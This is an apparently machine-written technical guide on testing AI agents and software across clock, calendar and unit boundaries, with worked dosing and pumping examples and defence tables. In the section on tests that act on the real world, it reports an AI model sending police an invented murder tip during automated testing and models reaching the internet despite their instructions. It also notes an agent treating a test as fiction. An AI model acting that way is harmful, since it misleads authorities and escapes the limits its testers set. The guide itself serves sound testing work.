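How early a test should start depends on how long the system keeps a value. If the agent looks up its UTC offset once a day, the test should start at least a day before the boundary. It should run until the agent has used something it stored before the boundary, which for a weekly report could be days later. A test of the 2012 leap second that stopped at midnight would have missed most of the Linux fault, because the affected machines stayed overloaded until someone intervened.

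The guides for the year 2000 problem also covered dates well after the midnight rollover. Microsoft's *Year 2000 Test Considerations* (1999) lists the first working days of January 2000, the end of that month and day 366 of the year. It also lists 10 October 2000, the first date that year with two digits in both the month and the day.

Some faults appear only after a restart. Route Fifty (1999) told a reader that some older PCs changed to 2000 correctly if they were on at midnight but not if they were off. A second version of the test is therefore worth running. It saves the agent's memory before the boundary, shuts everything down, and restores the memory after the boundary has passed.

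Simpler tests should come before tests that run the whole agent. GAO's *Defense Computers*, a 1999 report by the US Congress's audit office, puts tests of single programs, of programs working together and of whole systems before any end-to-end test. Testing an agent's date code on its own can reveal a fault there without running the language model.

### Ways to move the clock

The most direct method is to set the real clock on an isolated machine. The computer maker Digital published a procedure for doing this on its OpenVMS operating system. Testers first check that no software licence will expire during the test and back up every disk. They then disconnect the machine from the network and stop the programs that synchronise its clock, because those programs could undo the change or pass the false date to other machines. Afterwards they restore the original disks. Digital warned customers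 never to do this on a machine in everyday use.

Microsoft's *Testing the Windows NT Environment for Rollover Issues* (1999) also recommends turning off scheduling programs. That makes sense for a test of the computer's clock, but an agent's scheduler may be the part that fails, so it should stay on inside the isolated environment.

A date-simulation tool intercepts a program's requests for the time and leaves the real clock unchanged. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) called this much simpler than changing the clock, which required careful coordination among testers and caused problems with licences. But a tool controls only the requests it intercepts. Python's function for today's date used to get its time from another function, which a tool called time-machine controlled. In Python 3.15, the date function began reading the system clock directly, so a program under test could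 get the simulated time from one function and the real date from another. *Python: time-machine 3.3.0 lets your tests time-travel even faster* describes the fix. Before each test, the tester should read the time from every component and compare the results.

Some of these tools also freeze the clock by default. A test with a frozen clock can check how a program behaves at 01:30, but not how it behaves as time passes from the first 01:30 to the second.

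GPS receivers take their date from the satellites, so testers need a simulator that produces a satellite signal for the chosen date. According to Spectracom's *GPS Receiver Testing*, a typical test of the 2012 leap second took less than 35 minutes to set up and run on the company's simulators.

Testers can also use a simulator to find a receiver's private rollover date when the manufacturer has not published it. *Legacy Navigation*, a 2024 paper from the simulator maker VIAVI, recommends finding one future date on which the receiver fails and then running a binary search over the 20 years before it. Twenty years is about 7,305 days, so 13 more simulations are enough to identify the day.

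VIAVI tried this on two receivers. The first had firmware dated 26 September 2010 and reverted to that date when the simulated date reached 11 May 2030. This fits the pivot method, since 1,024 weeks after 26 September 2010 is 12 May 2030. The second receiver showed 1 November 2001 when the simulated date was 19 June 2021. VIAVI also calls this the firmware's build date, but its table gives the build date as 4 January 2001, and counting back 1,024 weeks gives 3 November 2001. Checking only whether the date was wrong would have missed these discrepancies, so testers should predict the faulty reading as well as the correct one.

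The firmware in the test must also match the firmware in use. In VIAVI's list of affected products, one Trimble timing receiver has a cutoff date of 20 December 2025 with firmware version 1.16, but 25 August 2029 with version 1.18. Microsemi's *GPS Week Rollover Application Note* also advises testing other dates besides the official rollover date.

### When clocks should agree and when they should not

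Testers should first move every clock forward together, including those of the databases and tools, to see how the agent behaves when all its systems are working properly. If one clock stays behind, the test can produce a failure that would not happen at the real boundary. For example, a tool still set to today's date may reject a request dated next year.

The next tests should make the clocks disagree, because real components do not always cross a boundary correctly. Microsoft's notes on Systems Management Server, a program that kept records of the PCs on a network, describe such a case. At the end of 1999, some PCs' clocks went back to 1980. The server already held a 1999 date for each PC's last scan and did not update it properly until the PC's clock had passed that date. Unless someone corrected the clock, the records could have stayed wrong for almost 20 years.

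Five clocks that can each be right or wrong give 32 combinations, which is usually too many to test. A reasonable minimum is one run with every clock right and one run for each clock in which that clock has its most likely error. For example, a GPS receiver might be 1,024 weeks behind, a calendar tool might be an hour off because of outdated time-zone rules, or a server might be half a second off because of a leap-second smear.

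Two correct clocks can also give an agent different years if one shows UTC and the other shows local time. In New York, this can happen from 19:00 to midnight every New Year's Eve. Microsoft's list includes times when UTC and local time are in different centuries, as they were in New York during those hours on 31 December 1999.

One component can also hide an error in another. Route Fifty warned readers not to trust the date in Windows 95, because Windows corrected the year to 2000 when the computer's built-in clock gave it as 1900. The tester should therefore read each clock directly.

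### How to decide whether the agent passed

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether behaviour in a test was correct. The simplest oracle is a known answer. Digital told testers that 1 January 2000 should be a Saturday and 1 March a Wednesday, which anyone could check on a printed calendar. In a simulated GPS rollover, the receiver's week number should rise by one at midnight, according to Racelogic's *LabSat Rollover*.

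An agent can often do a job correctly in several ways, so comparing its output with one reference answer would fail good runs. A better test checks a rule that every acceptable run follows, such as "the pump starts exactly once". The tester should check this rule against the pump's record, because the agent's summary could list one start when there were two. The record needs UTC times, because in a log that keeps only local time, a second start at 01:30 after the clocks go back looks like a duplicate entry.

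A test's source of correct answers should not depend on the clock under test. *A Review of the Enviro-Net Project* (2011), which discusses networks of environmental sensors, suggests checking recorded time zones by comparing several days of sunrise times from solar sensors with the expected times for that place. If the computer's time zone is an hour out, sunrise will appear an hour early or late. In the calendar benchmark SPAN, the same tool supplied both the agent's dates and the reference answers, so the two were not independent.

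Sometimes the right response is to refuse. Microsoft recommends entering 30 February 2000 to check that a program rejects it. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to book a call for 02:30 in New York on 14 March 2027, the agent should explain that this time does not exist. An oracle that counts completed bookings would mark that answer as a failure.

### Why running the faulty code is not enough

Programmers often measure their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a line can be wrong for some inputs and right for others. Perera, Aleti and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing*. They used an automatic test generator to look for 434 real bugs in six open-source Java projects, including the date library Joda-Time, and repeated each search 20 times.

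Every bug came with a repaired version of the code, which served as the oracle. A set of tests counted as finding the bug if every test passed on the faulty version and at least one failed on the repaired version. This works well for research, but someone testing a new agent has no repaired version.

The Joda-Time bug was in a function that creates a time zone from hours and minutes. The function rejected all negative minutes, so it could not create a zone 15 minutes behind UTC, written as 0 hours and −15 minutes. When every part of the code got the same search time, the generated tests ran the faulty code in 90 per cent of the 20 searches but found the bug in only 14.

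Many inputs run this code without exposing the bug. For example, both versions give an error for −4 hours and −150 minutes, the faulty one because the minutes are negative and the repaired one because they are below −59. The bug shows only when the minutes are between −59 and −1 and the hours are zero or negative. Perera and colleagues also tried a method that spends more time on code with many recent changes and repairs. With this method, about 110 tests per search ran the faulty code, compared with 26 before, and the bug was found every time.

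The other example is itself an encoding boundary. A function in a mathematics library checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. The product of 1,073,741,824 and 1,032 is too large for a 32-bit field, and the 32 bits that remain are all zeros, so the function behaved as though one of the numbers were zero.

With equal time allowances, about 31 tests per search took the faulty path, but none of the 20 searches found the bug. The search favoured inputs with a product close to zero, so it moved away from the very large products that overflow. The method that allowed more time found the bug in 7 of 20 searches. A tester who knew the width of the field could have immediately chosen two numbers whose product would overflow it.

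GAO (1998) made the same distinction when the US Congress asked how agencies should report their year 2000 tests. Agencies could measure how much of their date-dependent software they had tested, and they could separately list the conditions they had tried, such as the last day of 1999 or the first business day of 2000. A buyer assessing an agent should ask for the list of conditions, because tests can cover all the relevant software without ever crossing a boundary.

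### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only how the two outputs should be related. This suits agents because comparing two of their outputs is often easier than grading one.

| Change to the scenario | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
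| Move every date by a whole number of weeks | Hours between doses, number of pump starts | Every date in the output, by the same number of weeks |
| Give a tank's contents in US gallons instead of litres | The volume of fuel ordered | The numbers and units, if the order form also changes |
| Add the same angle to every longitude | Distances and turns | Longitudes, local solar time |

Shifting a scenario's dates by whole weeks is useful because it preserves the day of the week. For example, a shift of 574 weeks moves a scenario from Tuesday 19 January 2027 to Tuesday 19 January 2038, when signed 32-bit Unix time runs out.

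One test of longitude handling has an agent steer a ship at 10.00° E and avoid another at 10.02° E. Adding 169.99 degrees to both longitudes puts the ships at 179.99° E and 179.99° W, on opposite sides of the antimeridian. They are as far apart as before, so the agent should turn the same way at the same moment. If it ignores the other ship, it has probably calculated that the ship is almost 360 degrees away.

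Rotating the longitudes should change some outputs. If UTC stays fixed, the rotation moves local solar time by more than 11 hours, so an agent that controls the ship's lights may be right to switch them on in one version and off in the other. The rotation can also put a ship on land or inside a fishing zone, so open sea is the best place for this test. Shifting latitudes does not work the same way, because a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles.

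Moving dates has similar exceptions. An agent that sends no messages at weekends should behave differently if the tester moves the scenario from Friday to Saturday, and one that divides a month's rent by the number of days should give a different answer in February. When the clocks change, evenly spaced doses should keep their UTC times, but a morning reminder should keep its local time. The tester must establish what the user wants before deciding which output should stay the same.

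The conversion itself can be wrong. A temperature of 10 °C is 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F. A code for a missing reading, such as 9999, should not be converted. Tests that change units also need a tolerance for rounding, particularly if the order form accepts only whole gallons.

An agent that makes the same mistake in both versions passes a metamorphic test. For example, an agent that never gives any doses would pass every test that moves the dates, so these tests need an ordinary oracle too. The tester should also run each version several times to allow for the variation that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they changed only the date.

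### A worked example: one dose every six hours

Suppose an agent in New York controls a medicine dispenser. It has to give a dose every six hours, starting at 19:30 on Saturday 31 October 2026. The clocks went back from 02:00 to 01:00 that night, so these are the correct times:

| Dose | UTC | New York time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23:30, 31 October | 19:30 |
| Second | 05:30, 1 November | 01:30, the first time |
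| Third | 11:30, 1 November | 06:30 |
| Fourth | 17:30, 1 November | 12:30 |

A badly designed agent might turn the instruction into a list of clock times (19:30, 01:30, 07:30 and 13:30) and give a dose whenever the clock shows one of them. This works on most nights, but on this one the clock shows 01:30 at both 05:30 and 06:30 UTC, so the patient gets two doses an hour apart.

An obvious fix is to have the agent record the 01:30 dose and skip the second 01:30. This removes the extra dose, but the agent then waits until 07:30 local time (12:30 UTC), seven hours after the previous dose.

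The test starts at 19:00 on 31 October, so that the agent gives the first dose itself, and ends at 14:00 the next day. That is 19 hours by the clock but 20 hours of real time. A simulated dispenser records every dose in UTC. To pass, the agent must give four doses six hours apart, with each gap off by no more than five minutes.

| Agent | Doses (UTC) | Gaps in hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts elapsed hours | 23:30, 05:30, 11:30, 17:30 | 6, 6, 6 | Pass |
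| Follows the clock | 23:30, 05:30, 06:30, 12:30, 18:30 | 6, 1, 6, 6 | Fail |
| Follows the clock but skips repeats | 23:30, 05:30, 12:30, 18:30 | 6, 7, 6 | Fail |

Weaker oracles would miss some of these errors. Counting the doses, or only forbidding gaps shorter than six hours, catches the agent that gave five doses but passes the one that skipped the repeat. Checking only the gaps would pass an agent that stopped after the first dose. Comparing the local times with the list 19:30, 01:30, 07:30 and 13:30 would be the worst choice, because it would fail the only correct agent.

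A metamorphic test catches both faults without anyone calculating the correct times. The tester runs the same scenario a week earlier, from 19:30 on 24 October, when the clocks do not change. All three agents give doses at 23:30, 05:30, 11:30 and 17:30 UTC. One week later, only the agent that counts elapsed hours keeps those times.

Boundary-value testing suggests other starting times. If the first dose is at 19:59, the second is due at 01:59, and the agent that follows the clock still gives it twice. If the first dose is at 20:00, the second is due exactly when the clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:00, so this agent gives it once, an hour late. A tester who tried only 20:00 would find the late dose but miss the double dose, which is more dangerous.

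The spring change needs its own test. Suppose the first dose is at 20:30 on 13 March 2027, so the second is due at 07:30 UTC, or 03:30 local time. The agent that follows the clock waits for 02:30, which does not occur that night, then gives the next dose at 08:30. The patient goes 11 hours without a dose, and the autumn repair does not prevent this.

The rules behind these dates may also change. *Daylight Saving Time Ends Today* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in July to make daylight saving time permanent, and that it has stalled in the Senate. If the bill became law, New York would no longer repeat an hour in autumn, so a stored list of expected local times could be wrong, though a rule about elapsed hours would still be right.

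Further runs should vary the starting time, the city and the wording of the instruction instead of repeating the same night.

### How a test can mislead

Expired certificates are a common cause of false failures. Websites and online tools prove their identity with certificates that often last only a few months. If the tester moves the clock to January 2038, those certificates will have expired and the agent's tools will fail to connect. This can be mistaken for a year-2038 fault, although it would happen on any day that month. If the agent also fails in the control run, set to 12 January 2038, a week before the boundary, the boundary is not the cause. The tester can then issue certificates with longer lives and try again.

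A failed connection can also produce a false pass, because an agent that cannot reach the dispenser will not give a dose twice. A passing run should therefore include evidence that the agent did its ordinary work on both sides of the boundary.

Remote services stay on real time even when the tester changes the local clock. They may reject a request because its timestamp is months away from their own clock, or return today's news to an agent whose prompt gives a date in 2028. The language model may also be a remote service, and some providers add the real date to the prompt where users can't see it, so the model receives two dates. Testers can avoid these problems for most tools by using local substitutes. They may also need to replace the model with an open one on the isolated machine, which shows how the surrounding software behaves but not how the original model would.

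Setting the clock straight from 01:00 to 03:00 saves testing time but skips the two hours the agent would normally run through. Some schedulers drop the tasks due in the gap, others run them all at once, and timers that count elapsed time ignore the change. Speeding up the clock is also risky. At 60 times normal speed, a model that takes 30 seconds to answer appears to take half an hour, so the agent may miss a deadline it would easily meet in normal use.

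The test equipment can have boundaries too. *simulating gps week rollover with tria* (2015) reports that the C time library on the test computer reached its 2038 limit during a test that moved a GPS receiver through future dates. Digital advised customers to keep their year 2000 tests to dates before 19 January 2038 because of the same limit. Testers can avoid mistaking such failures for the agent's by checking the simulator and logging software against the inventory before a test.

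An unlikely date can also reveal the test. If the prompt gives the year as 2038 but every file and web page dates from 2026 or earlier, the agent may conclude the situation is artificial. It might then take more care than usual, or treat the task as fiction, as Gemini 3 did with the newsletter. The nearest suitable date is usually best, and the dates on files, messages and logs should match it. A control run set equally far in the future also helps, since strange behaviour on both dates suggests that the distance is the cause rather than the boundary.

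When the boundary is a counter's limit, the tester can often start the counter close to that limit without changing the date. The Linux kernel does this with its count of clock ticks, which on 32-bit machines rolls over five minutes after the computer starts, so programmers see any rollover faults within minutes instead of weeks.

The most serious problem is a test that acts on the real world. In June 1999, a year 2000 readiness test at a Los Angeles water treatment plant spilled 4 million gallons of sewage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council Demands Report on Sewage Spill* (1999), managers said that faulty programming closed a gate on a sewage pipe during a test of the emergency generator. The plant's date code may have been correct, but the test could still cause a spill because it operated a real gate.

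Agents can find more ways to do this than a fixed program can. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as part of an automated test, when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Removing the live tools is therefore safer than relying on instructions.

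Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not isolate it either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes evaluations in which a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models access to the open internet, although their instructions said they had none. Before starting the agent, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. In the dosing test, the simulated dispenser should have no connection to a real one, and the agent should have no password that works outside the test.

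## Choose defences and supervise the real crossing

A test can show that an agent gives a dose twice when the clocks go back, but someone still has to repair the fault and watch the system through the real crossing. No single repair covers every boundary, and each has its own way of failing:

| Defence | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Convert values to one standard form on entry | Components that mix units, time zones or longitude ranges | The source's label is wrong, or two programs both convert |
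| Store a time zone's name with its offset | Appointments that move unnoticed when a government changes its rules | It reveals a conflict but not which time the user wants |
| Measure durations with a monotonic clock | Wrong durations when the ordinary clock jumps | The reading means nothing after a restart or on another machine |
| Attach units to numbers | Adding gallons to litres | The unit is wrong, or disappears when the number leaves the program |
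| Put a version label on data | Reading a new format with old rules | The supplier changes the format but not the label |

### Convert on entry and keep the original

The program that receives a value should convert it immediately to the form the rest of the system uses, such as UTC or metres. Then no other program has to handle the supplier's format or be fixed if that format changes.

The main risk is converting twice, which is probably what happened to the later images in TerraMesh. If one program converts a speed of 80 kilometres per hour to miles per hour and a second program repeats the conversion, the result is 31 instead of 50, and both numbers are believable. The receiving program should store the original value and the conversion it applied so that an engineer can find and undo the mistake.

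Conversion can also discard information the system will need later. UTC works well for past events, but a future appointment stored in UTC can end up at the wrong local time.

### When a government changes the clock rules

On 1 November 2026, most of British Columbia stayed on daylight saving time permanently instead of putting its clocks back. Suppose a Vancouver clinic had booked a patient in January for 10:00 on 10 November. Under the rules at the time, Vancouver would be eight hours behind UTC on that date, so a calendar that kept only UTC stored 18:00. Vancouver is now seven hours behind all year, so the same entry shows 11:00 and a patient who relies on it arrives an hour late.

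The day before the change, CP24's *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) reported Google's warning that some events might appear an hour late. Some Microsoft services needed manual corrections. Island Health's *November 1 time change* told patients to use the time their clinic had given them, even if their calendar showed a different one.

Storing the local time with the zone's name, America/Vancouver, avoids this error because the program works out UTC from the latest rules. But every component needs those rules. The tz database, which most software uses for them, did not yet include the change in its release of 1 March 2026. In the IANA mailing-list discussion *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings*, the database's maintainers warned that some software might need code changes too. A quick check is to query each component for Vancouver's UTC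 offset on 1 December 2026. A result of −8 hours means the component has the old rules.

Storing the offset as well lets software notice the problem. Sharma and Bormann (2024), in *Date and Time on the Internet*, define a standard way to write both:

`2026-11-10T10:00:00-08:00[!America/Vancouver]`

The offset puts Vancouver eight hours behind UTC, but the new rules put it seven hours behind. The exclamation mark requires the receiving program to act on this conflict, for example by rejecting the entry or asking the user. Without the mark, the program may ignore the zone name.

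The standard also allows `2026-11-10T18:00:00Z[!America/Vancouver]`, where Z means UTC. This version has no local offset to conflict with the zone, so the program would show 11:00 without a warning. The first form is therefore safer for future appointments.

Neither form shows whether the user wants the local time or the UTC time to stay fixed. A medical appointment should stay at 10:00 local time, but an appointment to receive data from a passing satellite should stay at 18:00 UTC. An agent that makes bookings should record which time is fixed for each one.

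The time in an agent's prompt needs the same care. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Clock-in-Prompt Is a Correctness Boundary, Not a Log Field* describes an agent that booked a call for Tuesday instead of Wednesday. The time in its prompt was an hour old and came from just before midnight UTC, when it was already the next day for the user in Tokyo. The post recommends giving the agent the local time with its offset, zone name and weekday, and refreshing it at every step.

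### Measure durations with a clock that never goes back

Cox (2017), in the proposal that led Go to add monotonic readings, recommends using the ordinary clock to tell the time and the monotonic clock to measure durations. In early versions of Go, a program that asked to sleep for one minute would sleep for 61 minutes if the ordinary clock went back an hour during the sleep. Cox estimated that Go programs were measuring a duration in about 30 per cent of the places where they read the clock.

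An agent's tools can build in the same rule. A scheduling tool that accepts "wait six hours" is safer for spacing doses than one that accepts only "wake at 01:30".

A monotonic clock reading is useful only on the machine that made it, and on Linux the clock resets when the machine restarts. According to the Linux manual page *clock_getres(3)*, the usual monotonic clock also stops while the machine is suspended. If a medicine dispenser suspends itself for two hours to save power, an agent timing a six-hour wait with this clock will give the next dose after eight hours. The agent should also store the UTC time of the last dose so it can check the interval after a suspension or restart.

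### Attach units and versions to numbers

Some software libraries store a number and its unit together. If a program adds 500 US gallons to 100 litres, such a library converts the gallons and returns about 1,993 litres. If the program adds gallons to kilometres, the library raises an error.

This protection ends when the number leaves the program, unless the unit goes with it. Tools for a language-model agent can require a unit when they receive a number. For example, a fuel order form can reject "500" and accept "500 US gallons".

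A unit check cannot distinguish two quantities with the same unit. Height above sea level and height above the ground are both measured in metres, but confusing them could cause a drone to fly into a hill. The label therefore needs to name the quantity as well as the unit.

Version labels identify each record's format, and the receiving program has a list of the versions it can read. The program should reject an unknown version instead of trying to interpret it. With this check, a crop monitor using Sentinel-2 images would have stopped on 25 January 2022 instead of falsely reporting crop damage. But the program also stops for harmless changes, so someone has to review each new version promptly.

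### Limit how fast a value may change

Run-time checks look for values that the other defences missed. The simplest is a jump alarm, which fires when a value changes faster than the physical quantity it represents could.

Suppose a cargo ship near Fiji reports its longitude every minute. At 17° S, a degree of longitude is about 106 km, so a ship sailing east at 20 knots moves about 0.006 degrees a minute. An alarm fires if the longitude changes by more than 0.02 degrees between reports, which would mean a speed of nearly 130 km/h.

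| Time | Longitude | Plain subtraction | Circular difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 179.992 | | |
| 10:01 | 179.998 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 10:02 | −179.996 | −359.994 | 0.006 |
| 10:03 | −179.990 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With plain subtraction, the alarm fires at 10:02, when the ship crosses the antimeridian. The circular difference, which wraps the result into the range from −180 to 180, stays at 0.006, so the alarm stays silent. The alarm still catches real faults, such as the receiver suddenly placing the ship at 170° E, which would make the circular difference about 10 degrees.

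The false alarm does more damage if the software rejects the new reading and compares later ones with the last reading it accepted. Every position after 10:02 then differs from 179.998 by almost 360 degrees, so the software rejects them all and the agent acts as though the ship had stopped.

Even a circular alarm needs a limit that grows with the time since the last accepted reading. After ten minutes without a signal, the ship has moved 0.06 degrees in normal travel, three times the one-minute limit. The software should measure this time with a monotonic clock, because local time may have gone back an hour.

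A similar check works for clocks. The ordinary clock and the monotonic clock should advance by nearly the same amount between two readings. If the ordinary clock falls behind by one second, a leap second may be the cause. A local clock that falls behind by 3,600 seconds has probably left daylight saving time, and one that falls behind by 7,168 days has probably missed a GPS rollover.

### Compare independent sources

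Before the 2016 leap second, the RNT Foundation advised operators to use several independent sources of precise time. Independence matters more than the number of sources. If two of three GPS receivers have the same outdated firmware, both can report the same date in 1999 and outvote the correct receiver.

Even independent sensors may not help if the rule that compares them is faulty. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 people. According to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the aircraft had three units measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading from one of the first two units differed greatly from the others, the flight-control computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

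The check handled a single false reading, but one unit produced several, and two of them 1.2 seconds apart could get past it. The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus later redesigned the check. An evaluator should therefore test such checks with repeated faults at different intervals, including an interval exactly as long as any hold.

The investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled one quantity's value as another quantity. The unit also sent the false angles as valid data. Labels can therefore be wrong when the program that attaches them malfunctions.

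### Watch for sudden changes in the inputs

Another kind of alarm compares recent inputs with earlier ones. Suppose a feed reports car speeds with an average of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 20 km/h. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 2 km/h. If the supplier switches to miles per hour, the average reading drops to about 50, which is 15 standard errors below normal.

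Comparing each car's reported speed with its GPS speed distinguishes a switch to miles per hour from a traffic jam. In a jam both speeds fall, so their ratio stays near 1, but the unit switch lowers the ratio to 0.62.

Alarms like this need circular statistics for longitudes and headings, for the same reason as the jump alarm. They also miss repeated codes, such as the second 01:30.

### Decide what happens when a check fails

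An alarm is useful only if the agent has a safe response. It has four main options:

| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the last good value or an estimate | Short gaps and slowly changing quantities | The estimate drifts away from the truth |
| Hold the action | The action can wait, such as a payment | Waiting causes harm, or delayed tasks pile up |
| Ask a person | There is time, and the person has independent information | The person is asleep or sees the same false reading |
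| Fall back to a simpler controller | The process has to continue | The simpler controller uses the same faulty input |

Each response also needs a time limit. For example, a ship holding its course at 20 knots reaches a reef ten kilometres ahead in about 16 minutes. If the agent asks the captain for help, it should show the rejected readings, data from an independent source such as radar, and the time left.

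The Qantas flight shows how handing control to people can fail. The autopilot disconnected within seconds of the first false data, while the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers, still using data from the faulty unit, pushed the nose down. A fallback has to remove the suspect input from every controller that remains active.

Engineers should choose the response to each alarm in advance and build it into the software around the language model, because the model may not act on information it has.

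### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping was the hazard on the Boeing 787, even though it seems the safest response. The control unit for each main generator had a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second, which runs out after 248.55 days.

After the overflow, the unit went into failsafe mode. According to the Federal Register (2015), if all four units had started at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together. The aircraft would then lose all alternating-current power, regardless of the phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control. Failsafe mode might be a suitable response to a fault in one unit, but not to the same fault in all four.

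The US aviation regulator ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days, which took about an hour of work. Missing one shutdown would extend the interval to 240 days, which still left a small margin. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with new software.

The right response for an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a patient's vein, depends on the drug. Noradrenaline keeps up the blood pressure of some critically ill patients, and its effect fades within minutes, so a patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously if an agent stops the pump because two clocks disagree. It is usually safer to continue at the last confirmed rate and call a nurse at once.

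With a pump that gives extra doses of an opioid painkiller on request, the greater danger is giving too much, which can stop the patient's breathing. If the agent cannot tell how long ago the last dose was, it should refuse another and call a nurse.

### How NASA prepared for a New Year in orbit

NASA planned for the space shuttle's year-end rollover in unusual detail. At the end of an ordinary year, the shuttle's master clock went from day 365 to day 1, but its main flight computers went on to day 366. NASA had always chosen launch dates that avoided this mismatch. Before a flight in December 2006, the astronaut Joan Higginbotham told Fox News, "We're not really sure how they're going to operate" (*Shuttle Discovery Moved to Launch Pad*).

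Ceccacci, Knight and Stich (2006), in *STS-116/12A.1 Year End Roll-over (YERO) Options*, describe a full rehearsal that October with crew members, mission control and the communications network, which continued after the rollover through a simulated landing. NASA's *Initial Test Results STS-116 YERO SAIL Test* (2006) records that while the shuttle was on day 366 and the ground on day 1, controllers could not retrieve data on the relay satellites' positions from one server. The data came back once both were on day 1.

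The rehearsal found no problem serious enough to rule out a flight, but Ceccacci and colleagues recommended against using the procedure to launch after 17 December because limited testing might have missed something. NASASpaceflight's *NASA solves YERO problem for shuttle* (2007) reports that the shuttle landed before Christmas.

Moses (2007), in *Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)*, then set out a plan for later missions:

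- **Avoid critical moments.** The shuttle would not cross during launch, landing, docking, undocking or engine burns.
- **Delay the reset if necessary.** If midnight fell while the crew was asleep or on a spacewalk, the flight computers could stay on the old year for 12 to 24 hours.
- **Keep the old system available.** Mission control would restart its main servers at midnight but keep a second set on the old year until the shuttle had changed over.
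- **Make the equipment safe.** The crew would move the robot arm away from anything it could hit and switch it off during the reset.
- **Have a second route.** If the reset failed on one computer, the crew would shut it down and try another.

During the delay, the flight computers would be using their own, less accurate clocks. Ceccacci and colleagues give a worst-case drift of 7.5 seconds a day. At that rate, a computer would exceed NASA's normal limit of 0.1 seconds in about 19 minutes, so they planned to suspend the limit until the reset.

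The 2006 procedure also relied on equipment that was not normally essential. Under draft rules, the mission would have ended early if some of this equipment lost its backup. The 2007 version removed this dependence and cut the crew's work from about two hours to less than 20 minutes. But the shuttle's backup flight software still needed its own update from the ground before the crew could rely on it. A fallback controller can have the same boundary as the main one, so the fallback needs testing too.

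No shuttle flew over a New Year before the fleet retired in 2011, so the evidence for the plan comes only from rehearsals. In practice, NASA avoided the crossing, and that defence worked every year.

### A plan for the day

Most operators can't avoid a clock change, but they can use much of NASA's approach. Suppose an agent runs pumping stations in New York and has to start each pump once at the first 01:30 on 7 November 2027, when the clocks go back:

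| UTC | New York time | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October | 31 October | Finish updating time-zone rules and confirm that every component gives −5 hours for 8 November |
| 6 November, 15:00 | 11:00 | Save the data and settings, and have the on-call engineer start and stop a pump by hand |
| 7 November, 03:00 | 23:00 on 6 November | Suspend payments, deletions and other work that nobody can reverse |
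| 05:30 | 01:30 | Confirm that each pump starts |
| 06:00 | 02:00 becomes 01:00 | Compare every clock with UTC |
| 06:30 | 01:30 again | Confirm that no pump starts a second time |
| 09:00 | 04:00 | If all is normal, resume the suspended work gradually |
| 8 November | 8 November | Check that the daily report for 7 November covers 25 hours |

The operator should install the new rules at one station first, wait a few days and then update the rest. This limits the damage from a bad update, but every station must be updated before the crossing so that all stations use the same time that night. If the machines have counters that start when they are switched on, restarting them on different days also prevents them from failing together.

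Nobody can stagger a clock change within one city, and one engineer could not restart 200 pumps by hand. The operator therefore needs a tested way to switch every station to simple local control at once, and a list of which stations to visit first.

In *Time Guidance for Network Operators* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA asks operators what happens when they lose their source of time and "How would you know?" The plan should specify the signals and limits that would reveal a problem. Here, the engineer would act if a pump's own record showed two starts, or none by 05:35 UTC, or if any clock differed from UTC by more than a second after allowing for its time zone.

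Automatic actions that compare timestamps from different places need special attention. NASPI (2016), in a paper on leap seconds and electricity grids, warned that faulty time data could trigger protection systems unnecessarily if operators used it for critical control. An operator can suspend these actions for a few hours if people can safely take over, but should leave them running if a real fault would need a response within seconds.

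Monitoring should continue well past the boundary. Strowes found that some network measurement machines took up to two hours to correct their clocks after the 2016 leap second, so an engineer who stopped watching after ten uneventful minutes would have missed the delay.

Finally, the operator needs a way to recover if the crossing goes wrong. Restoring the previous software may bring back the old time-zone rules, and it will not correct dates already written to a database or recover water already pumped. The saved data, records in UTC and tested manual control cover more of what can go wrong. If the agent's memory lists the wrong number of starts, the engineer should correct it from the pump's record before the agent resumes work. Otherwise, the agent may start the pump again.

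## Decide how much testing is worth its cost

The New York pumping stations needed a week of preparation for a single repeated hour. An operator with 50 boundaries on its inventory can't spend that much on each, so it has to rank them. A simple ranking uses the expected loss per year:

*L* = *c* × *p* × *h*.

Here *c* is the number of crossings per year, *p* is the chance of a failure at each crossing, and *h* is the harm a failure would do, including the harm from every other copy that fails with it. Suppose the operator of 200 stations makes these rough estimates:

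| Boundary | Crossings a year | Chance of failure | Stations that fail together | Harm | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated autumn hour | 1 | 10% | 200 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Supplier changes a flow meter's unit | 0.2 | 50% | 80 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| True water level equals the sensor's fault code | 100 | 5% | 1 | $500 | $2,500 |

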